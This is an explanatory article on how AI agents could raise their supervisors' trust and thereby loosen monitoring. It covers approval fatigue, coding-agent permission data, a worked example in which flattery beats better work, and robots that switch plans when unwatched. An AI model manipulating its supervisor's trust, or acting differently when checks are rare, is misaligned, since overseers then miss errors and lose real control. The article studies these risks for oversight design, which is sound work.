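# Agents That Can Influence the Trust Signals Governing Their Own Supervision

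## What does it mean for trust to decide how closely an agent is supervised?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as editing a company's code, paying invoices, booking travel or steering a robot round a building. This definition follows *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay ranks agents by the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. It treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its abilities, so developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a less capable one do simple work alone.

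An agent that pays a firm's invoices still needs someone to supervise it. A clerk can approve each payment before it goes out, watch the agent as it works, or check some of last week's payments against the orders. The agent's monitoring rate is the share of its tasks that the clerk checks by any of these methods. At a rate of 100 percent, the agent saves the firm very little work.

Supervisors have to choose what to leave unchecked, and their trust in the agent is a natural guide. But the clerk's trust depends largely on what the agent does and writes. If more trust leads to fewer checks, anything the agent does or writes that raises the clerk's trust also loosens the agent's supervision, whether or not the payments have become more accurate.

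Checking an agent less can be reasonable, because checking takes time that could go elsewhere. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) include this trade-off in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, a game-theoretic study. An online buyer, for example, may need hours to establish that a seller's goods are not fakes. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, built the same trade-off into a game. In each round, the player either watches a robot carry out an errand, such as fetching coffee, or labels images for an extra 100 points. A completed errand earns 100 points. If the robot fails, a player who was watching and stops it gets 50 points, while a player who was labelling images loses 200. On average, watching scores higher than labelling only if the robot's chance of failure is above about 29 percent (or 40 percent, if the player keeps the labelling points after a failure).

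### An attitude, a property and a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on automated machinery (*Human Factors*, 2004), is the standard source for distinguishing three things that everyday talk blurs: trust, reliance and trustworthiness. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person then does. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what people ask of it, whatever anyone believes about it.

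Trust influences how much operators rely on a system but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but rely on it anyway because they doubt themselves more. The invoice clerk might think poorly of the agent and still approve forty payments in a row on the last afternoon of the quarter.

Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Trust is appropriate, or calibrated in their terms, when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust is overtrust and too little is distrust, and both have done damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Calibration also has to be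 specific to the task. An agent may deserve nearly complete trust on domestic invoices and very little on those in foreign currencies, so a clerk with one overall impression of it will misjudge it on at least one kind of invoice.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust needs a stable standard of correctness, whereas an AI system may change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and with them the standard by which the user judges it. The objection is strongest for open-ended work. Talking with the agent can't change whether a payment matches its order, but it may change what the user considers a good strategy memo.

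People also have trouble separating trust from trustworthiness when they rate AI predictions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each saw fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions. For every case they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and they hardly distinguished among the three. Their judgements also did not become better calibrated over the fifteen cases. The participants were laypeople who saw few examples, so experienced supervisors may do better. Still, a rating that a firm records as "trustworthiness" may be another measure of the rater's attitude.

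### Measuring the attitude

Trust is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly, so firms and researchers use trust signals. A trust signal is any measurement they take to show how far a supervisor trusts an agent.

Questionnaires are the most familiar way to measure trust. A well-known short one goes back to Bonnie Muir's research on how operators come to trust automated machinery. It has four items: predictability (can the supervisor anticipate what the machine will do?), dependability (does it behave consistently?), faith (is the supervisor generally confident in relying on it?) and overall trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan gave this questionnaire to their players after every round and turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

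*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty measures of trust and identifies several weaknesses in questionnaires. Filling one in interrupts the work, so people do it rarely, and the scores miss changes in trust between questionnaires. People who fill one in after the work is done may misremember how much they trusted the system. Answers also match behaviour only loosely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between stated trust and behaviour, and others that found gaps. In one case the gap was wide enough that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

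A high score is ambiguous too, because without a separate measure of the agent's reliability, a score of 4.8 out of 5 could be well calibrated or badly wrong. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) interprets the scores on a nine-item trust scale and treats the top answer, "I trust it completely", as a possible sign of overtrust. This judgement is reasonable, but it didn't come from the data. The 938 respondents had watched short videos about face recognition, and nobody measured how well the systems worked for them.

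The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a one-question questionnaire. It is appealing because it takes the user only a second. But users can press it before they find out whether the answer was right, and it records nothing from those who don't press it. A thumbs-up also does not distinguish trust from gratitude, amusement or relief at a short reply.

Other signals come from what supervisors do. A firm can count how often the clerk approves the agent's proposals, or how often the clerk interrupts and takes over. Agents that ask permission before acting, as many coding agents do, generate these counts automatically. But trust is only one cause of this behaviour. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare, that people fall back on their own judgement when risks are high, and that operators with too little to do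 may double-check routinely. An approval rate of 99 percent could come from a clerk with good grounds for confidence or from one who has stopped reading the proposals.

Perret and colleagues define trust behaviourally, as reduced monitoring. They reason that outsiders can count checks but cannot easily read the internal states of people or language models. In their model, players meet repeatedly and in each round either cooperate or exploit the other. A trusting player starts by checking every move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber exploitative ones by more than a set threshold, the player checks only occasionally, with a fixed probability. If the player detects a single betrayal, it goes back to checking every move for the rest of the game.

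This definition makes trust easy to measure but ignores why someone checks less. A clerk who checks half as much because the firm has assigned them a second agent to supervise would count as more trusting. The definition also cannot be used to test whether trust lowers monitoring, because it already treats less monitoring as more trust. That test requires a signal of trust measured separately from the checks.

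### From the signal to the next check

A trust rule is any rule or habit by which a higher trust signal lowers the monitoring rate. Zahedi and Sreedharan included an explicit trust rule in their model of a supervisor. In their simulation of a Mars rover, the supervisor has four levels of trust, with values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76, and watches with a probability of one minus that value. The supervisor therefore always watches at the lowest level of trust and watches 24 percent of the time at the highest.

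A firm could adopt a similar written policy of reviewing every payment until the clerks' average rating of the agent reaches four out of five, and one payment in ten after that. It could also drift into this pattern without anyone deciding to. Lee and See describe a cycle in which greater trust leads to less vigilant monitoring, which leads to greater trust. How strong this habit is remains an empirical question. Lee and See rely partly on a 1996 experiment by Muir and Neville Moray, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat that experiment as failed.

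Written or habitual, the rule closes a loop:

1. The agent acts.
2. The supervisor's trust signal moves in response.
3. The monitoring rate moves the opposite way.
4. The agent's later results depend on the new rate, because checks determine which of its actions go through and which of its mistakes anyone finds.

Those results then affect the next measurement of trust. In the rover simulation, the rover has a more efficient plan available than the one its supervisor expects. If the supervisor sees the rover following that plan, the supervisor stops it, trust falls, and the rover incurs a penalty for the unfinished task. If nobody is watching, the rover finishes, and the supervisor finds the job done and trusts the rover more. The unexpected plan therefore never raises trust at the lowest trust level, where the supervisor always watches. At the third level, where the only difference is that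 the supervisor watches less often, the plan raises trust 51 percent of the time.

Similarly, in Perret and colleagues' model, when a partner defects by accident in an unchecked round, the trusting player never learns of it and keeps cooperating. This can help, because it stops one slip from ruining a good partnership. The rover's supervisor loses nothing either, because Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the rover's model of its task is correct, though they acknowledge it may not be. Without that assumption, the loop could raise trust in a bad agent much as it does in a good one, until a check happened to catch a failure. Whether the agent gains from this depends on the measure its developers optimise it for, but any gain would have to come through step 4.

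Much depends on why the signal rose at step 2. The agent may have done better work, so the payments contained fewer errors and the clerk noticed. In that case, trust rose along with trustworthiness, and the firm may be right to monitor the agent less.

The agent may also have made a better impression with the same work. Lee and See collected considerable evidence that surface features have this effect. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it included a formal photograph of the author, and people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its imagery was more realistic. In the rover model, the plan that the supervisor expects reliably raises trust, even though it reaches the same goal less efficiently than the alternative. A better impression can also be an accurate one. Zahedi and Sreedharan also allow the rover to send an explanation that corrects the supervisor's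 mistaken picture of the task. If the supervisor had trusted the rover too little, an accurate explanation brings trust closer to calibration.

The remaining route is direct persuasion, where the agent's messages address the supervisor's trust itself. The invoice agent might tell the clerk that its record is excellent, promise after an error that it won't happen again, or argue that reviewing every payment wastes the clerk's morning. Zahedi and Sreedharan note that researchers have already studied apologies and promises as ways for robots to repair trust. The agent may keep such a promise, but when the clerk reads it and decides to check fewer payments, the payments are no more accurate than before.

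## Do supervisors check less as trust grows?

A clerk who reads the agent's promise may trust it more, but supervision loosens only if the clerk then checks fewer payments. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with current AI systems. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) notes that little has been documented about trust behaviour in people's everyday use of conversational AI. Driving simulators allow more direct tests, because researchers can ask drivers how much they trust the car while recording where they look.

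Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway, and let them watch YouTube on a tablet. The experimenters asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. On a sunny drive, average trust was 5.7 and participants spent 42 percent of the time looking at the tablet. On the next drive, there was heavy rain, the car swerved slightly, and half of the participants' fee seemed to depend on how the drive went. Trust fell to 3.8 and tablet time to 27 percent. People therefore watched the road more when they trusted the car less. But rain and swerving are good reasons to watch the road even if one trusts the car, so lower trust may not have caused the extra watching.

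On a third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane. Drivers who experienced this early on lost trust in the car, and their trust took several ratings to recover. Their monitoring increased but dropped again almost at once, although it should have stayed high for longer if monitoring simply followed trust. With about 20 drivers, this is only a hint. Earlier work is divided. Kohn and colleagues describe monitoring as inversely related to trust, while Ebinger and colleagues list several driving studies that found this correlation and others that did not.

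Rules can also sustain monitoring while trust rises. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people drive a simulated city route five times over about two weeks. Trust at the start of each drive rose modestly, but drivers looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time throughout, probably because the car sounded an alarm whenever they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for 10 seconds in any 30. The alarm did not guarantee useful attention. On the last drive, the car failed to react to a construction barrier, and two of the 22 drivers whose system had worked flawlessly until then crashed into it.

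Two studies of people at work suggest that the kind of trust matters. In *Understanding Is Key*, railway signallers who had more faith in their automation and understood it better left it unmonitored more and intervened less. Their view of its reliability or competence was less closely linked to either behaviour. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking about its output. General trust in generative AI did not significantly predict how much critical thinking they reported. If that holds more widely, a firm would learn more about its clerks' checking by asking them whether the agent can handle foreign invoices than by asking whether they trust it. Both findings are correlations, and the second relies on people's own accounts of their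 thinking.

### What users of a coding agent approve

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default, and it published usage figures to support the change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

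A 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands may be harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which is more telling because it shows that their approval rate varies with the kind of request, even within one product.

The gap seems to come from how users divide work with the agent, and trust can hardly explain it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The user probably has an opinion about what a plan proposes, while a permission prompt often concerns a technical step that the user was glad to hand over. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one. If a firm combined plans and prompts into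 one approval rate and used it as a trust signal, the signal would rise whenever the agent submitted fewer plans.

### One dangerous command among many

Approval rates don't reveal whether users would notice a command that they ought to refuse, so Anthropic ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful, because only the text was different.)

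The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check, a classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations, blocked 937 of the same set, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed 6 that they caught, and the remaining 110 got past both.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and the drop may not reflect growing trust or fatigue. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click from the start. Long sessions also can't be the main problem, since even the testers who saw the command early approved it about 83 percent of the time.

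It is unclear how far these numbers apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working in their own projects and had no files to lose. A developer with a real codebase at stake might read more carefully, or less carefully after months of harmless prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and the experiment compares its new default with inattentive people rather than careful ones. The company had conceded in its earlier post that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. But the command was blatant, and a subtler one would presumably have got past even more testers.

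Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found similar lapses. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some could write rules in advance about what to allow, but they set most of these rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day. According to Salerno, Gao and colleagues' summary of the results in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's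 task.

### Fatigue, habit and convenience

After enough prompts, reviewers stop looking closely at what they are approving, a problem usually called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. By the 300th request, the reviewer may be clicking by reflex, and that could be the request that matters. More prompts can thus mean less supervision without any change in trust, even though a system that asks for approval 300 times looks safer than one that asks five times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that work at Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. An agent could also cause it by accident, by asking too often.

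People may also stop checking for convenience, even when they are fully alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompting them. Some users accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it carefully would have helped little.

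Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and their respondents gave all of these reasons. About 32 percent said they pay less attention once the agent has performed reliably several times, which is trust in the ordinary sense. About 34 percent had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 42 percent sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee stopped caring about the requests because they all looked alike. Another would read nothing and ship whatever worked if they had three hours to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants in future. The same warning applies to a trust rule that relies on approval rates, because the clerk approves more when reading less, and the firm then cuts the checks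 further.

Researchers could, in principle, separate these causes. Fatigue should lift after a break. Habit should persist after a night's sleep but weaken when a prompt looks unfamiliar. The effect of convenience should vary with deadlines and the effort each check takes. Trust should be specific to an agent and a kind of task, and fall when that agent fails. Neither Anthropic's logs nor its tester study varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so they show how much people approve and miss but don't show which cause is responsible.

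Experiments that stage a failure come closer to answering this question. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in others it had a silent defect that the tests missed. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

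The participants had only a handful of tasks each, so fatigue from hundreds of prompts cannot explain the result. Renewed trust after a success would explain it, but so would the fading of a brief alarm, and the 11 tasks came from just six participants. Asking the participants how confident they were would also have given a firm little warning of missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

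### From approving to interrupting

Someone who no longer approves each action may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked both approvals and interruptions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among more experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

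The two trends are compatible, because a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt to correct it. Users may therefore have moved from approving actions beforehand to intervening during the work, and supervision may have fallen less than one would infer from the auto-approval figures. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32 percent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which usually requires following the work. But in 17 percent they stopped the agent because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7 percent they had enough help to continue alone.

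Interruption counts still can't measure the monitoring rate, because they don't distinguish a user who watched closely and found nothing to correct from one who wasn't watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some respondents must do both, depending on the task.

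Anthropic offers further reasons for caution. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people gradually changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and people who distrusted the agent probably did not use it that much.

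The timing of supervision matters as well as its amount. Developers can usually test code and undo changes before release, so stepping in late often does little harm. But if the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the clerk who interrupts it afterwards is too late to stop the payment.

### When the supervisor is another AI agent

AI agents increasingly check one another's work, and experiments on them can rule out some of the explanations that complicate the human studies. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a series of escape games. Escaping requires a four-part password, and each agent knows the answer to only one part. An agent can pay a coin, from a starting stock of four, to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Leftover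 coins count as score, so agents have to weigh the points they lose by checking against the risk of relying on a wrong answer.

Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that fixed when its answers were right. Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games to measure how often it checked by default. If a model checked less than this when it could remember a good record, Chen counted the difference as trust.

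| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Fourth agent always right | Fourth agent wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When their teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent, and the two smaller models cut theirs much less. One mistake in the first game kept Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, on average, about as often as it did without memory, while Sonnet ended up checking as little as if there had been no mistake.

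Failures also reduced trust that had already formed. When the scripted agent failed twice after three good games, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9, well above their levels with a flawless teammate. After a first-game mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the agent that had failed, whereas Opus and Sonnet spread theirs across the whole team.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and most models had not returned to their lowest level of checking after eleven games. The spacing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24 percent after two failures several games apart, even though the second of those failures was more recent. Chen suggests that the models compress the record into a story, in which two failures add up to "unreliable" only if they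 are adjacent.

General caution and convenience cannot easily explain these results, because the price of a check never changed and each model served as its own baseline. The results are good evidence that remembering a teammate's record can reduce monitoring, but they don't show that an attitude of trust does so, since Chen, like Perret and colleagues, defines trust by the reduction in checks. The setting was also simple, with arithmetic puzzles and only five runs per model with the flawless teammate. That teammate earned its record by being right, and it could not exploit the reduced checking because it followed a script.

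As in Perret and colleagues' model, mistakes could go unnoticed when nobody checked. The models never saw directly that an answer was wrong. They could infer it only when somebody paid for a check and got a different result, or when an agent died after submitting a bad password.

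## When does an agent gain from shaping its supervisor's trust?

Unlike the scripted agent in the escape games, most agents can adapt what they do. Developers train or program them to do well by some measure, such as the number of payments completed in an hour. An agent has an influence incentive over the clerk's trust if changing that trust would improve its score, whether or not the agent wants to be trusted. The incentive comes from how the firm has arranged the work and the scoring, so an engineer can look for it before the agent processes any invoices.

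A common tool for this is the causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what in a decision. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the score its developers optimise it for (its utility), and circles for everything else that matters, such as the clerk's trust. Arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows into the square show what the agent knows when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent behaves optimally, and one variable is changed to the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has an incentive to control that variable if this change alters its expected utility, whichever optimal strategy it follows. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed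 path, following the arrows, leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. This means the agent must be able to influence the variable, and the variable must affect the agent's utility.

One example is a system that recommends posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so a system that maximises clicks has an incentive to change those opinions. It might favour posts that stir strong emotions, for instance, if emotional users are easier to predict. The incentive disappears if the designers instead score the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but doing so no longer raises the system's score. A similar objective could remove an agent's incentive to influence its supervisor's trust.

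What the invoice agent does and writes would affect the clerk's trust, which would affect the monitoring rate through the trust rule, and the monitoring rate would in turn affect the agent's score. How monitoring affects the score depends on what the developers count. Checks may delay payments, or the clerk may find errors that count against the agent. If the firm checks one payment in ten whatever the clerk thinks, trust can't affect the score through monitoring. But if the developers train the agent on the clerk's ratings, trust affects the score directly.

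The test also doesn't establish whether the agent would benefit from raising the clerk's trust or lowering it. Suppose the developers count every payment that reaches the wrong supplier, and the clerk corrects any errors the checks reveal. Checks then improve the agent's score, so the agent might gain if the clerk trusted it less.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a diagram can establish that an agent has no instrumental goal of influencing something, but not that it has one. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, and in a given case it may not. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, even a strong incentive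 may go unused because the agent had too little data or training, lacked the ability, or settled on a strategy that was good enough. They expect incentives to influence people to be more common where influence takes little effort, and they note that optimising over many steps gives an agent more opportunities to influence them.

Ruling out an incentive is safer, but only if the diagram is right. A firm may set a fixed checking rate and conclude that trust no longer affects monitoring. But if its clerks check payments less carefully when they expect them to be fine, trust still affects monitoring, and the diagram is missing an arrow between the two.

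### Flattery against better work

A calculation with invented numbers can show why an agent might choose the easier way to raise trust. Suppose that the clerk's trust signal runs from 0 to 1 and that the monitoring rate is one minus the signal. Each check lowers the agent's score on its developers' measure by 3 units, perhaps because the payment has to wait. With trust at 0.4, the clerk checks 60 percent of payments, and the agent loses an average of 1.8 units per payment. With trust at 0.7, however the agent raised it, the clerk checks 30 percent and the average loss falls to 0.9 units, a gain of 0.9 units per payment.

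The agent can do this by flattering the clerk, which costs it 0.1 units per payment, or by working more carefully, which costs 0.5 units and cuts its error rate from 5 percent to 2 percent. Assume that the clerk picks payments to check without regard to where the errors are, and that checking a faulty payment always catches the error.

| | Before | With flattery | With better work |
|---|---|---|---|
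| Trust signal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Monitoring rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent's saving on checks, per payment | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent's cost of raising trust, per payment | – | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent's net gain, per payment | – | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Unchecked errors, as a share of all payments | 2% | 3.5% | 1.4% |

The agent gains twice as much from flattery as from better work. Flattery also lets more errors through, because the agent makes as many mistakes as before and the clerk checks half as often. With better work, fewer errors get through even though the clerk checks less. The trust signal is 0.7 in both cases, so a firm that looked only at the signal could not tell flattery from better work.

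The agent's gain also depends on how much it loses from each check. If it lost 1 unit per check instead of 3, the higher trust would save it 0.3 units per payment. It would then still gain from flattery but not from better work. In this example, the same holds for any loss between about 0.33 and 1.67 units per check.

This calculation did not penalise the agent for its errors. If the developers deducted points for every error, improving its work would become the agent's better choice once the penalty exceeded about 13 units. But they would have to know about every error. If they could penalise only the errors that the clerk catches, at a monitoring rate of 30 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about 44 units. Fewer checks therefore reduce both the clerk's chance of finding mistakes and the agent's incentive to work carefully. No calculation can settle whether flattery influences real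 supervisors this much.

### A robot that plans around trust

Zahedi and Sreedharan designed a robot that uses its supervisor's trust in this way, but it earns that trust by carrying out errands honestly rather than by flattery. Their planner, the program that chooses the robot's actions, builds up trust early to use later. In each round, the robot receives a task and its supervisor's current level of trust, which in their experiment came from the players' questionnaire scores.

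As in the rover example, the robot chooses between the plan its supervisor expects and a more efficient one. The expected plan always raises trust by one level, until trust reaches the top. The efficient plan raises trust by one level if the supervisor isn't watching, and lowers it by one level if the supervisor is watching and stops the robot. In the general model, trust can also stay the same, and the probability of this is higher the closer the plan is to the supervisor's expectations. Zahedi and Sreedharan set this probability to zero for the efficient plans in their tests.

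The planner then calculates a penalty for each choice. If the supervisor isn't watching, the penalty comes only from the plan's own steps. If the supervisor interrupts an efficient plan, the penalty comes from the steps taken so far and the unfinished task. The planner weights these two penalties by the chance that the supervisor is watching, adds the discounted penalties of future rounds, and picks the plan with the smallest total at each trust level. The efficient plan may therefore be the wrong choice when trust is low, because the supervisor will probably stop it and the loss of trust will lead to more watching in later rounds.

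| Trust level | Chance the rover's supervisor watches | Efficient plan lowers trust | Rover's choice | Office robot's choice | How often players watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 100% | already lowest | expected | expected | 72% |
| 2 | 74% | 74% | expected | expected | 64% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% | expected | efficient | 52% |
| 4 (highest) | 24% | 24% | efficient | efficient | 23% |

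The simulated Mars rover followed the plan its supervisor expected until trust reached the top level, then switched to its efficient plans. Its expected long-run cost, starting from the lowest trust level, was about 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always followed the expected plan. The coffee-fetching robot in the office game switched one level earlier. When Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the monitoring rates, the discount and the order of the tasks, most settings produced the office robot's policy.

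In a test of this policy, 79 students each supervised the office robot for ten rounds. The trust-aware robot followed the policy, while others always took the route students expected, always took the efficient one, or picked between the two at random. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the efficient route. Trust grew somewhat faster with the robot that always took the expected route than with the trust-aware one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

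The total cost, which combines the robot's steps with the minutes that players spent watching, averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always took the expected route. The errand at the highest trust level probably explains most of this gap, because its expected route went through rubble and cost 500, while its efficient route cost 19. On the other three errands, the expected routes cost 8, 12 and 17, and the efficient ones 6, 6 and 8. Six rounds of the rubble errand alone would cost 3,000, so the experiment is better evidence that the policy can lower the cost than of how much it usually would. The researchers also excluded players who watched in three rounds or fewer, which would tend to remove those who trusted most readily.

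The last column of the table shows how often players monitored the robot at each trust level. Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated these rates from the three groups without the trust-aware robot, using questionnaires to measure trust separately from the checks. Players watched about 72 percent of the time at the lowest trust level and 23 percent at the highest, with most of the drop between the top two levels. But each trust level was paired with a different errand, which could account for part of the difference. Players could also earn extra points by not watching, and they risked only points and a small bonus. A similar study of robots that collect objects, *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), estimated that most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, especially in complex tasks.

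An earlier paper from Zahedi's group, *To Monitor Or Not* (2019), treated the same switch in behaviour as a hazard. It considers a robot that follows a safe but less efficient plan under observation and changes to a more efficient one when the supervisor looks away. A robot might do this without any ulterior motive, because it has to satisfy several supervisors with different expectations. The paper models this as a game and looks for random checking schedules that would keep the robot to the safe plan with less effort than constant watching. Four years later, a robot that changes its plan when checks are rare had become the recommended design. The main difference is that the later model assumes the efficient plan is a good one.

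### Bottles first, and dropping them on purpose

A robot can also build trust through the order of its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that clears a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick the object up themselves. The team earns 1 point if the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses no points for a dropped bottle, 4 for a dropped can and 9 for a broken glass. If the person steps in, the team gets nothing.

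This robot cannot observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from what has happened so far. Chen and colleagues fitted its model of people to data from 222 online participants. Their trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell more steeply when it had been high. People stepped in less as their trust grew, mostly for the risky objects. However, including trust in the model only slightly improved its predictions of people's choices.

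The trust-aware robot picked up the bottles first and left the glass until last, because people let it try the bottles even when they had little trust in it. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. Of 201 online participants, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. In a laboratory test with 20 people and a real robot arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored higher in both experiments.

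Average trust over the task, though, did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes affect people's trust more. When the other robot picked up the glass at the start, trust jumped. The trust-aware robot's advantage may therefore come from having people's trust at the right moment, when it reached for the glass. A firm that averaged its clerks' ratings over a month would miss this kind of effect.

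The robot never failed in either experiment, so the trust it gained was warranted. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would break the glass in nine out of ten attempts. Letting it try would lose the team 7.8 points on average, and the best outcome would be for the person to step in. The simulated robot now reached for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was most likely to stop it.

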